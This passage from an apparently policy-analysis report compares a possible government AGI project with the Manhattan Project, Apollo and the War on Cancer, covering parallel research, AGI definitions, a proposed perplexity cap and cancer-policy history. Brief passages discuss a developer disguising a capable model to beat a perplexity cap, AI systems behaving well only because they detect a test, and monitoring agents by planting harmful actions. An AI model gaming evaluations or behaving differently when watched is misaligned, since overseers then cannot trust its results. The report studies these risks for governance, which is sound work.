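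|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Building two prototypes at once costs less on average than building one, even before counting the time saved. The second adds $10 million but raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which saves $12 million on average. Trying up to three designs one after another costs the least but takes the longest. If delay costs $1 million a month, building three at once is best, and if it costs more, four or five may be. Scherer's more general model also finds that backing more routes makes sense when success is worth more and when each route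 is less likely to work.

Nelson recommends running rival projects in the cheap early stages and dropping the weaker ones as estimates improve. The Manhattan Project went well beyond this, with Groves building rival plants at full scale. K-25 alone cost about $500 million, as much as Conant had expected all five routes to cost. This made sense only because Groves thought time mattered more than money, as it did in a war against a country that might get the bomb first.

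As well as running several routes in parallel, the Manhattan Project's leaders added a route midway, combined routes and moved people from one to another. Lenfle therefore objects that economists have usually treated a parallel approach as a race with one winner. At Hanford, chemists found that their chosen process for extracting plutonium did not suit a later step, so they used the runner-up for that step. Lenfle argues that adapting in these ways requires managers who, like Groves and Oppenheimer, can see every route and have the authority to shift resources.

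### What happens when routes share a weakness

The value of having several routes depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, which has a 60% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a 50% chance. If it is false, they all fail. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the chance that at least one works is much lower:

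0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 58%

Adding more routes that depend on the same assumption barely helps. A sixth raises the total chance of success to 59%, and even a thousand could not raise it above 60%. But a sixth route with the same 30% chance that does not depend on the assumption raises it to 71%. Even an independent route with only a 10% chance raises it to 62%, more than another dependent route would.

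The wartime routes had fairly independent risks of failure. A poor barrier could stop K-25 without affecting Y-12, and neither plant was affected by spontaneous fission in plutonium. The routes did share some assumptions, such as that a fast chain reaction would cause a large explosion.

### How different are AI developers' methods?

Several frontier developers are already trying to build AGI in parallel, although nobody planned it that way. They reveal little about how they train their models, so outsiders can't easily tell how independent their routes are. Their publications suggest that they mostly use the same method. They train a transformer, a type of neural network Google researchers introduced in 2017, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Then they train it further by trial and error, rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

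New methods also spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By the end of February 2025, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released reasoning models too. Developers converge partly because they choose from much the same list of ideas. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge.

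The companies differ in their data, chips and training details, and Kaplan's figures show how much those details can matter. So one developer could well succeed where another fails. But if the basic recipe cannot produce AGI, they will probably all fail. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text prediction will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in 2025 to found a company that is trying another approach.

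How much this matters depends on how likely the recipe is to work. The 60% in the example is illustrative, and a higher figure seems reasonable after the progress of the past two years. If the shared assumption has a 90% chance of being true and each route still has a 30% chance overall, the chance that at least one of five routes succeeds is 78%, only five points lower than if the routes were fully independent.

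### What merging the developers would save and lose

A merged project could avoid paying for the same work several times. Each developer now gathers its own data, runs its own first stage of training and rediscovers tricks that its rivals already know. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* shows with a simple probability model that some duplication is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate too much.

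In Tadepalli's model, two equal developers that pooled their staff and compute would progress twice as fast as either would alone. This estimate is optimistic because it depends on nobody leaving and on the larger organisation being just as easy to run.

A merger would lose less variety if the developers' methods were already alike. In the example where the developers share an assumption that has a 60% chance of holding, five separate developers have a 58% chance that at least one succeeds. A merged project could match that with three internal routes if its extra resources raised each route's chance of success from 50% to 70% when the assumption holds. With only one route, it would need to raise that chance to 97%.

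However, a merged project might not keep three routes open, because its director could become convinced that one method was best and close the others, as the American committee nearly did in 1942. According to the Department of Energy history, wartime rivalry between the laboratories working on uranium separation also added to their sense of urgency.

Safety is another argument for having fewer projects, one that Nelson's theory does not cover. When a uranium plant failed, the main loss was money and time. A developer that lost control of a very capable AI system could harm everyone. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Merging them would reduce the danger if the merged project's risk were lower than that. A larger and faster project might be riskier than any of the five, but it would have no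 domestic rival to race against.

### Unpopular routes and failed experiments

A government could leave the developers separate and fund work that competition discourages, most clearly research on methods that don't rely on the usual approach. Companies have good reason to favour a method that already sells, but as the calculation above shows, an independent approach that will probably fail can raise the overall chance of success more than another conventional project.

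This could cost far less than the Manhattan Project. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, the chips for ten separate training runs of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $8 billion, or 6% of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would amount to in 2026. Staff and preliminary experiments would add a lot to that. Small grants might not be enough, though, because some methods may show their value only at large scale, as in Davidson's hypothetical example. Researchers would need access to a lot of compute.

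Having more than one government funder would also be wise. Thermal diffusion was available in 1944 because the Navy had continued to support it after the bomb project's leaders turned it down. If Bush and Conant had controlled all uranium research, Abelson's work might have ended in 1942. But Groves's central authority allowed the Army to copy Abelson's plant quickly once it became useful.

Combining AI methods would be harder than connecting the uranium plants. A technique for choosing training data may work equally well at another company, but engineers cannot simply join two finished models. They can train one model on another's answers (distillation), but leading developers generally forbid rivals to do this with their models. A government that paid for the research could make sharing a condition of its contracts.

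Governments could also help developers learn from each other's failures. A company gains little by telling competitors which experiments failed, so several may pay to repeat the same ones. An agency could collect these results in confidence and share them among participating firms, a limited version of the research pooling in the wartime synthetic rubber programme. Scherer found that parallel projects become more worthwhile when they can learn from each other as they go.

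The agency would need to share each experiment's methods as well as its result, because a failure may be due to a poor test or to conditions that later change. In 1941, capable physicists on a British committee rejected plutonium, and later calculations cast doubt on their decision. If the Americans had accepted that decision as final, they would not have built Hanford.

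## What would count as finishing an AGI project?

Groves could fund rival routes to the bomb because all of them would be judged by whether the bomb exploded. AGI has no comparable test. The best models of late 2026 already qualify under some definitions and fall well short under others. A government that funded an AGI project would have to choose a definition, and its choice would determine what the project built and when it could stop.

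### Two goals that anyone could check

Martin and Halina write in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded. The success of the Moon landing on 20 July 1969 was just as unmistakable, and a large part of the world watched it on television.

Kennedy made Apollo's goal easy to check. On 25 May 1961 he asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the decade was out. He specified a task, a place and a deadline, so a robot lander, a flight around the Moon, or a landing whose crew died on the way home would not have counted.

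Engineers could work backwards from both goals. A bomb needed a certain amount of fissile material at a certain purity, which determined how much the plants had to produce. The weight of the lunar lander and its fuel helped determine how powerful the rocket had to be. A contractor could therefore tell whether its part was good enough without understanding the rest.

### What the leading definitions require

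OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do in the economy with little help.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, their "Levels of AGI" separate how well a system performs from how wide its range of tasks is. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone.

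*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide intelligence into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Each area is worth 10%, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025.

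These definitions give different answers for the best models of late 2026, as does the one in the U.S.-China commission's proposal:

| Definition | What a system must do | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Probably not |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Probably |
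| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% across ten areas of ability | Probably not |
| U.S.-China commission | Surpass the sharpest human minds at every task | No |

The case for "Competent" is that models now write software, solve mathematical problems and answer professional questions better than most people trained to do so. But most paid work consists of other tasks, many of them physical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. Models are unusually good at that kind of work, so the share of work they lead across the whole economy is probably much lower.

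The Hendrycks test is hard to pass for a different reason. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, because a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it. A later model that still scored zero there but got full marks in the other nine areas would score 90% and not qualify as AGI, even if it did excellent research. Developers can get round the problem by having a model save notes and reread them, but people may disagree about whether that counts as memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't state whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

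Even "human-level" is ambiguous. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ greatly in ability, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results. Suppose a skilled adult scores 100 on each of ten tasks, and a model scores 150 on eight of them and 40 on the other two. The model's average is 128, so it passes on average and on most tasks, but it fails if it must match the adult on every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the argument over when AGI will arrive to differences like these.

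Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that would build it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) warns that each company's definition tends to reflect what its own models do best. The paper reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested some current models may already be a kind of AGI, since Claude can code about as well as the company's best engineers. That comparison is good evidence about coding, but it covers only one occupation.

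A lot of money can depend on whether an AGI project counts as finished. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some terms of their partnership depended on whether it had. A government paying for AGI would need a similar arrangement and would have to tell the panel which definition to use.

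### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond AGI that surpasses people in virtually every field.

The order instead defines "Super Intelligence" to cover whatever existing law calls AI, according to the text quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which includes an email spam filter. A federal project to build "Super Intelligence" in the order's sense would already be complete, because such systems exist.

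The government may yet adopt a stricter meaning of "super intelligence". The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meanwhile, usage varies. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. The Energy Department announced Genesis Mission awards for "Super Intelligence", but half of the twelve projects it listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names.

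The order did not change what any AI system can do or give any programme a new target, but it could complicate legislation. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he presumably means something more advanced than ordinary AI such as spam filters. A law that funded or banned superintelligence would have to define the term, or courts and agencies could interpret it in two very different ways.

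### Why AGI has no launch day

Developers release new models every few months, and each is better than the last at some things and not much better at others. In 2023, Microsoft researchers already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. If AGI is a matter of degree, there may never be a model that is clearly the first AGI.

After a model's first training, developers can also train it further, give it new tools or let it work longer on each problem. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that, as with Anthropic's Sonnet models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A project that declared its goal missed after the first stage of training might have been wrong a few months later.

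A finished model can also run as millions of copies if there are enough chips. An AGI that could run as only a few copies would have much less effect than one that could do the work of a million people, even if both passed the same test.

Most of AGI's effect would then come from its use. Kennedy's goal was the Moon landing itself, whereas a trained model achieves nothing until people use it, and companies may take years to reorganise around it. Martin and Halina therefore think the electrical grid is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. The grid began in private hands, grew piecemeal with no clear completion date, and changed the economy gradually as people connected it to other things.

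The lack of a clear finish would be a practical problem in a race. A country that beat its rival to a Moon landing would know it had won. Two countries racing to AGI could each believe they were ahead, or that the other had secretly finished, so neither would have an obvious reason to stop.

### How to tell that AGI is a sprint away

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) is the best early attempt at this problem. Levin and Maas leave aside what AGI is and ask at what point a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach it within a few years. They call that stage the "runway" and a project begun then a "sprint".

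Their central idea is a problem's "surface area", meaning how far people can divide it into pieces and work on them at the same time. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. The science was too immature for anyone to know what to spend the money on. By 1942 scientists could list the problems, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosives, and assign engineers to each.

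Levin and Maas suggest six signs that AI has reached the runway:

- Researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to AGI if they solved them all.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of compute, data or training time will buy.
- Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as hardware, than on rare insights.
- There are several ways round each likely obstacle.
- Experiments give results quickly.
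- Well-informed companies and governments start behaving as if AGI is close.

In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached the runway. No AI laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, and they expected a Manhattan-sized effort to be more than private companies could afford. Companies now invest several times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy. By the sixth sign, AI looks much closer to the runway than it did, and the second and fifth signs are at least partly present. But companies also build data centres to serve customers, so a data centre is weaker evidence of a belief in AGI than a secret government plant would be.

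The first sign is the hardest to find. Levin and Maas add that the list of sub-problems would need a research goal about as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the Moon. AI researchers have many open problems, such as giving models lasting memory and making them reliable over long tasks, but they don't agree that solving these would be enough to produce AGI.

A government can also start an AGI project too early. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative. Levin and Maas say people would now call the initiative's goal AGI. DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what reaching it would take. Levin and Maas expect more projects to start too early, but think even nine failed sprints would not show that a tenth would fail.

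Martin and Halina were more sceptical of the whole comparison. Writing in 2019, they listed five conditions that helped the bomb project and that they thought AI lacked:

- Physicists had done most of the basic science before the project began.
- The technical problem was narrow and well defined.
- Refugees from Europe had joined a new generation of American physicists, and the war turned nearly all of them to one goal.
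- A wealthy state was willing to spend an unprecedented amount.
- The people doing the work were afraid that Germany would get the bomb first.

Private investment has since removed most of the fourth difference. The first has mattered less than they expected, because developers have built very capable models without a theory of intelligence. The bomb project had gaps in its science too, as the plutonium gun showed. Experts remain spread among competing firms. Many of them now fear losing a race, though to a commercial rival or China rather than to an enemy in a world war.

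Their second point, that more money and staff will not settle what an AGI project is supposed to build, has held up best. Martin and Halina note that researchers who study animals have long struggled to agree on a test of general intelligence.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common yardstick for progress in AI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, and that developers should compare how well their models do it. The measure is perplexity. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then:

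perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, a model that gave the first piece a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each piece had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. This threshold was meant to limit the pace of development rather than define its completion, but the dispute that followed shows how hard it would be to write one number into an AGI project's goal.

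Perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A government that judged its project by perplexity would have seen almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived. Perplexity then improves sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Some of the graph's shape could be an artefact of OpenAI's small text sample, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

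Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity fails to capture. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So a cap on perplexity might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, and developers facing a cap would presumably put more effort into improvements that perplexity doesn't capture.

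Kaplan raised the same worry in reply to Pachocki. A limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

A developer could also cheat by making a capable model look weak. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it looks useless. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in training. The paper still supports a limit as a first standard that others could improve.

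The most serious difficulty with using perplexity as a finish line is that nobody knows how low it can go, a point Pachocki himself raised. Even a perfect predictor could not guess every word a person will write next. There is also no known perplexity at which a model becomes AGI.

### What measurable targets can do

A defender of an AGI project could accept all this and reply that the project could set its own target without an agreed definition. Suppose a government asked for a system that, by the end of 2029, could complete 90% of a secret set of month-long engineering jobs without help, for less than it would cost to hire people. Like Kennedy's sentence, this target sets a task and a date, and outsiders could check the result. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a definition nobody can test has no practical use.

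AI is also unusually well suited to intermediate targets. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that "scaling laws" roughly predicted what a training run would achieve from the resources that went into it. Kaplan still uses pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. In Ivanov's sample, a model's perplexity and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in capability scores. By contrast, when the United States began its War on Cancer in 1971, nobody could predict what cures a given amount of funding would produce.

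This reply answers much of the objection about management. With such targets, a government could see whether its money was buying progress, compare contractors and cancel work that fell behind. It would also know when it had what it paid for, though it would then have to decide what to do next, as NASA did.

The trends are less useful for judging how far away AGI is. They can change, as they did when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found faster gains on its index from about that time. Even when a model's score is predictable, its abilities may not be, so researchers could hit every target on schedule and still be surprised by what their next model could do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

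Safety is even harder to define as a target. Kennedy's goal included bringing the astronauts home alive, and everyone could see whether that happened. AI developers have no comparable event after which they can stop worrying, because a system that behaves well in a thousand tests may behave badly in a situation nobody tested, or may behave well only because it has detected the test.

Partial measures are possible. Anthropic has proposed tracking how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and a project could require its developers to monitor every agent. Monitoring alone wouldn't show whether harmful actions were being caught, so the project would also have to plant some and count how many the monitors caught. Pachocki's proposal depends on a safety milestone of this kind, but developers haven't yet agreed on one. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a convincing safety argument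 would be even easier to game than perplexity.

A safety target for the system itself would also not cover how its owners use it. Martin and Halina think AI most resembles the Manhattan Project in this respect. The project met its technical goal with the Trinity test, and three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, although a group of the project's scientists had urged the government not to use the bomb in war.

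## What happened when the moonshot model was applied to cancer?

Two and a half years after the first Moon landing, the United States began a campaign against cancer that its supporters compared to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. After President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, the government's main cancer research budget more than tripled in six years. The campaign led to important discoveries in biology and some better treatments, but not to a general cure, and the cancer death rate kept rising until 1991.

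### Mary Lasker's campaign

*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces the Act to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s and whose husband had died of cancer in 1952. By the late 1960s federal spending on medical research was growing more slowly, and Lasker wanted a new cause that would restore faster growth. She found a model in a 1968 book by the physician Solomon Garb, who drew three lessons from the space programme: money could attract scientific talent, an independent agency worked better than one inside a department, and a clear goal helped.

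In December 1969 Lasker bought full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of cancer drugs, as saying that a cure was close and the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon. The advertisements suggested conquering cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Both houses of Congress later unanimously endorsed that date.

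In April 1970 the Senate set up an advisory panel. It had 13 scientists and 13 laypeople, according to the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*. Lasker helped choose the members, including Republican businessmen who might win Nixon over. Benno Schmidt, who ran an investment firm, chaired the panel, and the staff director came from a nuclear reactor programme. In December the panel recommended a national plan, a budget rising to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976, and a new cancer agency independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research organisation.

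The panel's recommendations made the scientific case look stronger than it was. Panel members settled their main recommendations nearly two months before they finished the scientific report, which listed 103 promising areas of research and was more like a survey of a whole science than a project plan. The Manhattan Project began with five routes to fissile material, and its leaders knew what each was supposed to produce.

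In January 1971, Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research and called for the kind of "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Rettig attributes this partly to politics. Senator Edward Kennedy was about to introduce the panel's bill, and Nixon's staff did not want a possible opponent in the 1972 election to take the lead on such a popular issue.

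### "We would have put the money in the wrong areas"

Most of the scientists who testified welcomed more money but objected to the separate agency and to the comparison with the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. John Cooper, who spoke for the medical schools, told senators that nobody had the kind of scientific understanding of cancer that had made those two projects possible.

One senator asked whether the country would already have conquered cancer if it had spent Apollo's budget on it over the previous ten years. Robert Marston, the director of NIH, said "absolutely no", because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". The most promising research of 1971 was in fields that had looked much less important in 1961.

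Nixon conceded much of this a few weeks after his speech. He told Congress that the space programme had been a technological challenge that needed no new theory, but medical research still needed breakthroughs that money often could not produce.

Schmidt replied that the panel was copying how NASA was organised, not claiming that the science was equally advanced. This answer isn't very convincing, because independence helped NASA and the Manhattan Project mainly by letting managers act quickly once they knew what to build. Advances in cancer research often came from neighbouring fields such as genetics and virology, so separating cancer from the rest of NIH might have slowed them. James Shannon, Marston's predecessor, went further in a letter that The Cancer Letter reprints, predicting that "uncritical zealots" and experts in public relations would decide what scientists studied.

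Lasker's side had a reasonable argument too. Directed research had produced antimalarial drugs during the war, before anyone had a full theory of malaria. By the early 1970s, drugs had raised the median survival of children with acute leukaemia from four months after diagnosis to three years in many clinics. Doctors had achieved that largely by trying drugs and combining the ones that worked, and more children would have died if they had waited for basic science to finish.

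### What the Act changed

The proposal for a separate agency failed, and the National Cancer Institute stayed inside NIH. But Congress gave it unusual independence. The president would appoint its director, who could send a budget request straight to the White House, and NIH could not change it. A three-member panel would report delays directly to the president. The Act also authorised 15 new cancer centres and revived a programme to bring better diagnosis and treatment to ordinary hospitals.

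Rettig's figures show how quickly the institute grew compared with the rest of NIH:

| Fiscal year | National Cancer Institute budget | Share of NIH research institutes' budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $233 million | 20% |
| 1972 | $379 million | 26% |
| 1973 | $492 million | 29% |
| 1974 | $527 million | 30% |
| 1975 | $692 million | 34% |
| 1976 | $762 million | 35% |

The budget reached $815 million in 1977 and $940 million in 1979. Adjusted for inflation, it slightly more than doubled from 1971 to 1977. Supporters had promised that other medical research would not suffer, but funding for the NIH institute that paid for the most basic biology rose only from $160 million in 1971 to $187 million in 1976, a cut after inflation.

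Even so, the institute's 1977 budget was only about 0.04% of GDP, a tenth of what the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. A defender of the moonshot model could say that the country never really tried it on cancer. But Marston's answer also applies to a larger budget, because even with more money, nobody would have known which of the 103 areas to spend it on.

### Managing discovery with charts

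The institute had been trying to plan research like engineering since before the Act. In the early 1960s Carl Baker, later its director, and Louis Carrese, an industrial sociologist, adapted a method engineers used to schedule the development of complex systems. They called the result the "convergence technique". Planners stated an objective, compared ways of reaching it, chose priorities and broke the work into projects. They drew a chart showing how the projects fitted together and what staff, equipment and money each needed. Unlike engineers, they could not give firm completion dates, because nobody knew how long a discovery would take.

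They first used the technique in 1964 on what became the Special Virus Cancer Program. Scientists had shown that viruses caused some leukaemias in chickens, mice and rats. The programme's premise was that viruses also caused cancer in people, and that finding those viruses would allow researchers to develop vaccines or other ways to prevent the disease. It started with $10 million and by 1971 was spending $31 million a year on contracts, more than the institute's contract programmes for cancer drugs or cancer-causing chemicals.

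The research contracts were controversial. Under a grant, a scientist proposes a question and other scientists judge whether it deserves money, whereas under a contract, officials decide what work they want and pay someone to do it. Contracts suited tasks such as producing laboratory animals or testing thousands of chemicals, but they were riskier when officials had to guess where a discovery would come from.

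Many of the programme's projects depended on the premise, and charting the steps in order could not make it true. One group in this field surveyed cancer patients for adenoviruses, a family that causes tumours in newborn hamsters. The results were negative, and the researchers turned to another family, the retroviruses, according to the memoir *Steve Oroszlan*.

In 1973 the institute's advisory board asked a committee under Norman Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, to review the programme. In March 1974 the committee reported that research on cancer viruses was worthwhile, but that it was too early to aim for vaccines, as scientists had done with polio, because nobody understood how the disease worked. It also found that the programme's officials dominated contract reviews, that contractors helped judge proposals, and that some contracts extended the officials' own research.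 The committee was "quite sure" that the same money, awarded competitively to more laboratories, would have achieved much more. The institute brought in outside advisers and made its reviews stricter.

The premise later proved partly right. Viruses cause a minority of human cancers, including most cervical cancers and many liver cancers, and vaccines now prevent some of them. But the viruses that cause those two cancers are not the retroviruses the programme had come to focus on.

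Tumour viruses proved even more useful as tools for studying cells. A chicken virus carries a gene that makes cells cancerous, and in 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues reported that healthy chickens have a version of the same gene. This suggested that damage to a cell's own genes could cause cancer without any virus. According to *Cancer Genes*, research on tumour viruses led scientists to recognise cancer as a genetic disease. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* says the research also helped start genetic engineering, because biologists such as Paul Berg wanted to use a tumour virus to carry new genes into animal cells.

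The programme deserves only part of the credit for these discoveries. Research on tumour viruses began in 1910, and Berg proposed his method in 1970, before the Act, in an application to the American Cancer Society, a charity. But the extra money sped up the field. Some of the benefits reached patients much later. The leukaemia drug imatinib, which American regulators approved in 2001, blocks the product of a damaged gene. Scientists had first identified the normal version of that gene through a mouse leukaemia virus. A chart from 1964 could not have included the drug, because nobody yet knew the gene existed.

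Baker expected the Act to pass and began planning the whole national effort. About 250 scientists in 40 panels produced a seven-volume plan. According to Rettig, the plan was useful for explaining the programme to Congress, but officials made little use of it in running the research. By 1977 Schmidt, who had led the campaign for a national plan, was stressing basic research and telling the president that scientists were still "profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer".

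### What happened to the death rate

Supporters of the programme often pointed to five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. That share can rise without anyone living longer if doctors find cancers earlier. Suppose a cancer will kill someone at 70 whatever doctors do. The patient counts as a five-year survivor if doctors find it at 64, but not if they find it at 67.

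John Bailar and Elaine Smith avoided this problem in "Progress Against Cancer?", a 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, by using the age-adjusted cancer death rate, which removes the effect of changes in the population's mix of ages. The rate rose 9% between 1962 and 1982, from about 170 to 185 deaths per 100,000 people. Bailar and Smith concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer and should move money from treatment to prevention.

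The measure was a good one, but 1982 was early to judge research that had expanded only ten years before. Lung cancer also dominated the trend. It usually appears decades after people start smoking, so many of the lung cancer deaths in 1982 resulted from smoking in the 1940s and 1950s. Research could have prevented those deaths by 1982 only by producing a far better treatment than anyone had.

The cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and has fallen since. In January 2026 the American Cancer Society reported that the rate had dropped 34% by 2023, which meant about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if it had stayed at its peak.

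The best breakdown of what saved lives comes from a 2024 study by Katrina Goddard and colleagues in *JAMA Oncology*. They modelled deaths from cancers of the lung, breast, bowel, prostate and cervix between 1975 and 2020, and estimated that prevention, screening and treatment had together averted 5.9 million:

- Less smoking accounted for nearly all of the roughly 3.5 million lung cancer deaths averted, and so for more than half of the total.
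- Screening accounted for most of the rest. It averted nearly all the cervical cancer deaths in the estimate and about four-fifths of those from bowel cancer.
- Better treatment accounted for about a fifth of the total, and for three-quarters of the breast cancer deaths averted.

These five cancers are the ones where prevention and screening help most, so the study understates what treatment has done for others, such as childhood leukaemia. But the 1971 campaign probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for the fall since 1991. Government scientists had already warned the public about smoking in 1964, and smoking fell mainly because of publicity, taxes and restrictions on where people could smoke.

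American leaders have since set less ambitious goals. In 2022 President Joe Biden, who had led a "Cancer Moonshot" as vice president, set a goal of halving the cancer death rate in 25 years, but without new money (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). To meet it, the rate would have to fall by about 2.7% a year, roughly twice the average pace since 1991.

### Nelson's "The Moon and the Ghetto"

Richard Nelson, the economist who had studied parallel research at RAND, published *The Moon and the Ghetto* in 1977. He asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poor city neighbourhoods. Part of his answer was political, because people disagreed about what they wanted and some stood to lose from any solution. The other part was that nobody knew how to do some of the things everyone wanted, such as teaching disadvantaged children much more effectively.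 Apollo had neither problem to the same degree, because engineers understood rockets well enough to plan the work and few people stood to lose if astronauts reached the Moon.

Cancer is a useful test of this argument because almost everyone wanted fewer people to die of it. That agreement and a large budget did not make up for missing knowledge. In the case of smoking, scientists already knew by 1964 that cigarettes caused lung cancer and that quitting reduced the risk, but tobacco companies and many smokers resisted change. The largest reduction in deaths came from acting on existing knowledge despite political opposition, which a research agency modelled on NASA was not designed to do.

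### Is AI more like the Moon or more like cancer?

The strongest objection of 1971 applies much less to a project to build AGI, because more compute and research have reliably produced more capable models. Cancer researchers could not have said how far another $100 million would reduce the death rate. A clinical trial could also take years to show whether a treatment worked, while AI developers can often test an idea in days or weeks.

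The War on Cancer is therefore poor evidence that a government AGI project would waste its money. But it does show that if progress stopped following the current trend and developers needed a new idea, a larger budget might fund many more projects that all depended on the same mistaken assumption.

Understanding and controlling AI looks more like cancer than like a moonshot. Researchers know many ways a model can go wrong, but they lack a general account of why a model pursues one goal instead of another. They also have no single measure, like the death rate for cancer, that would show whether control was improving. They have to rely on tests, and test results can improve without the danger falling, much as five-year survival can rise without the death rate falling.

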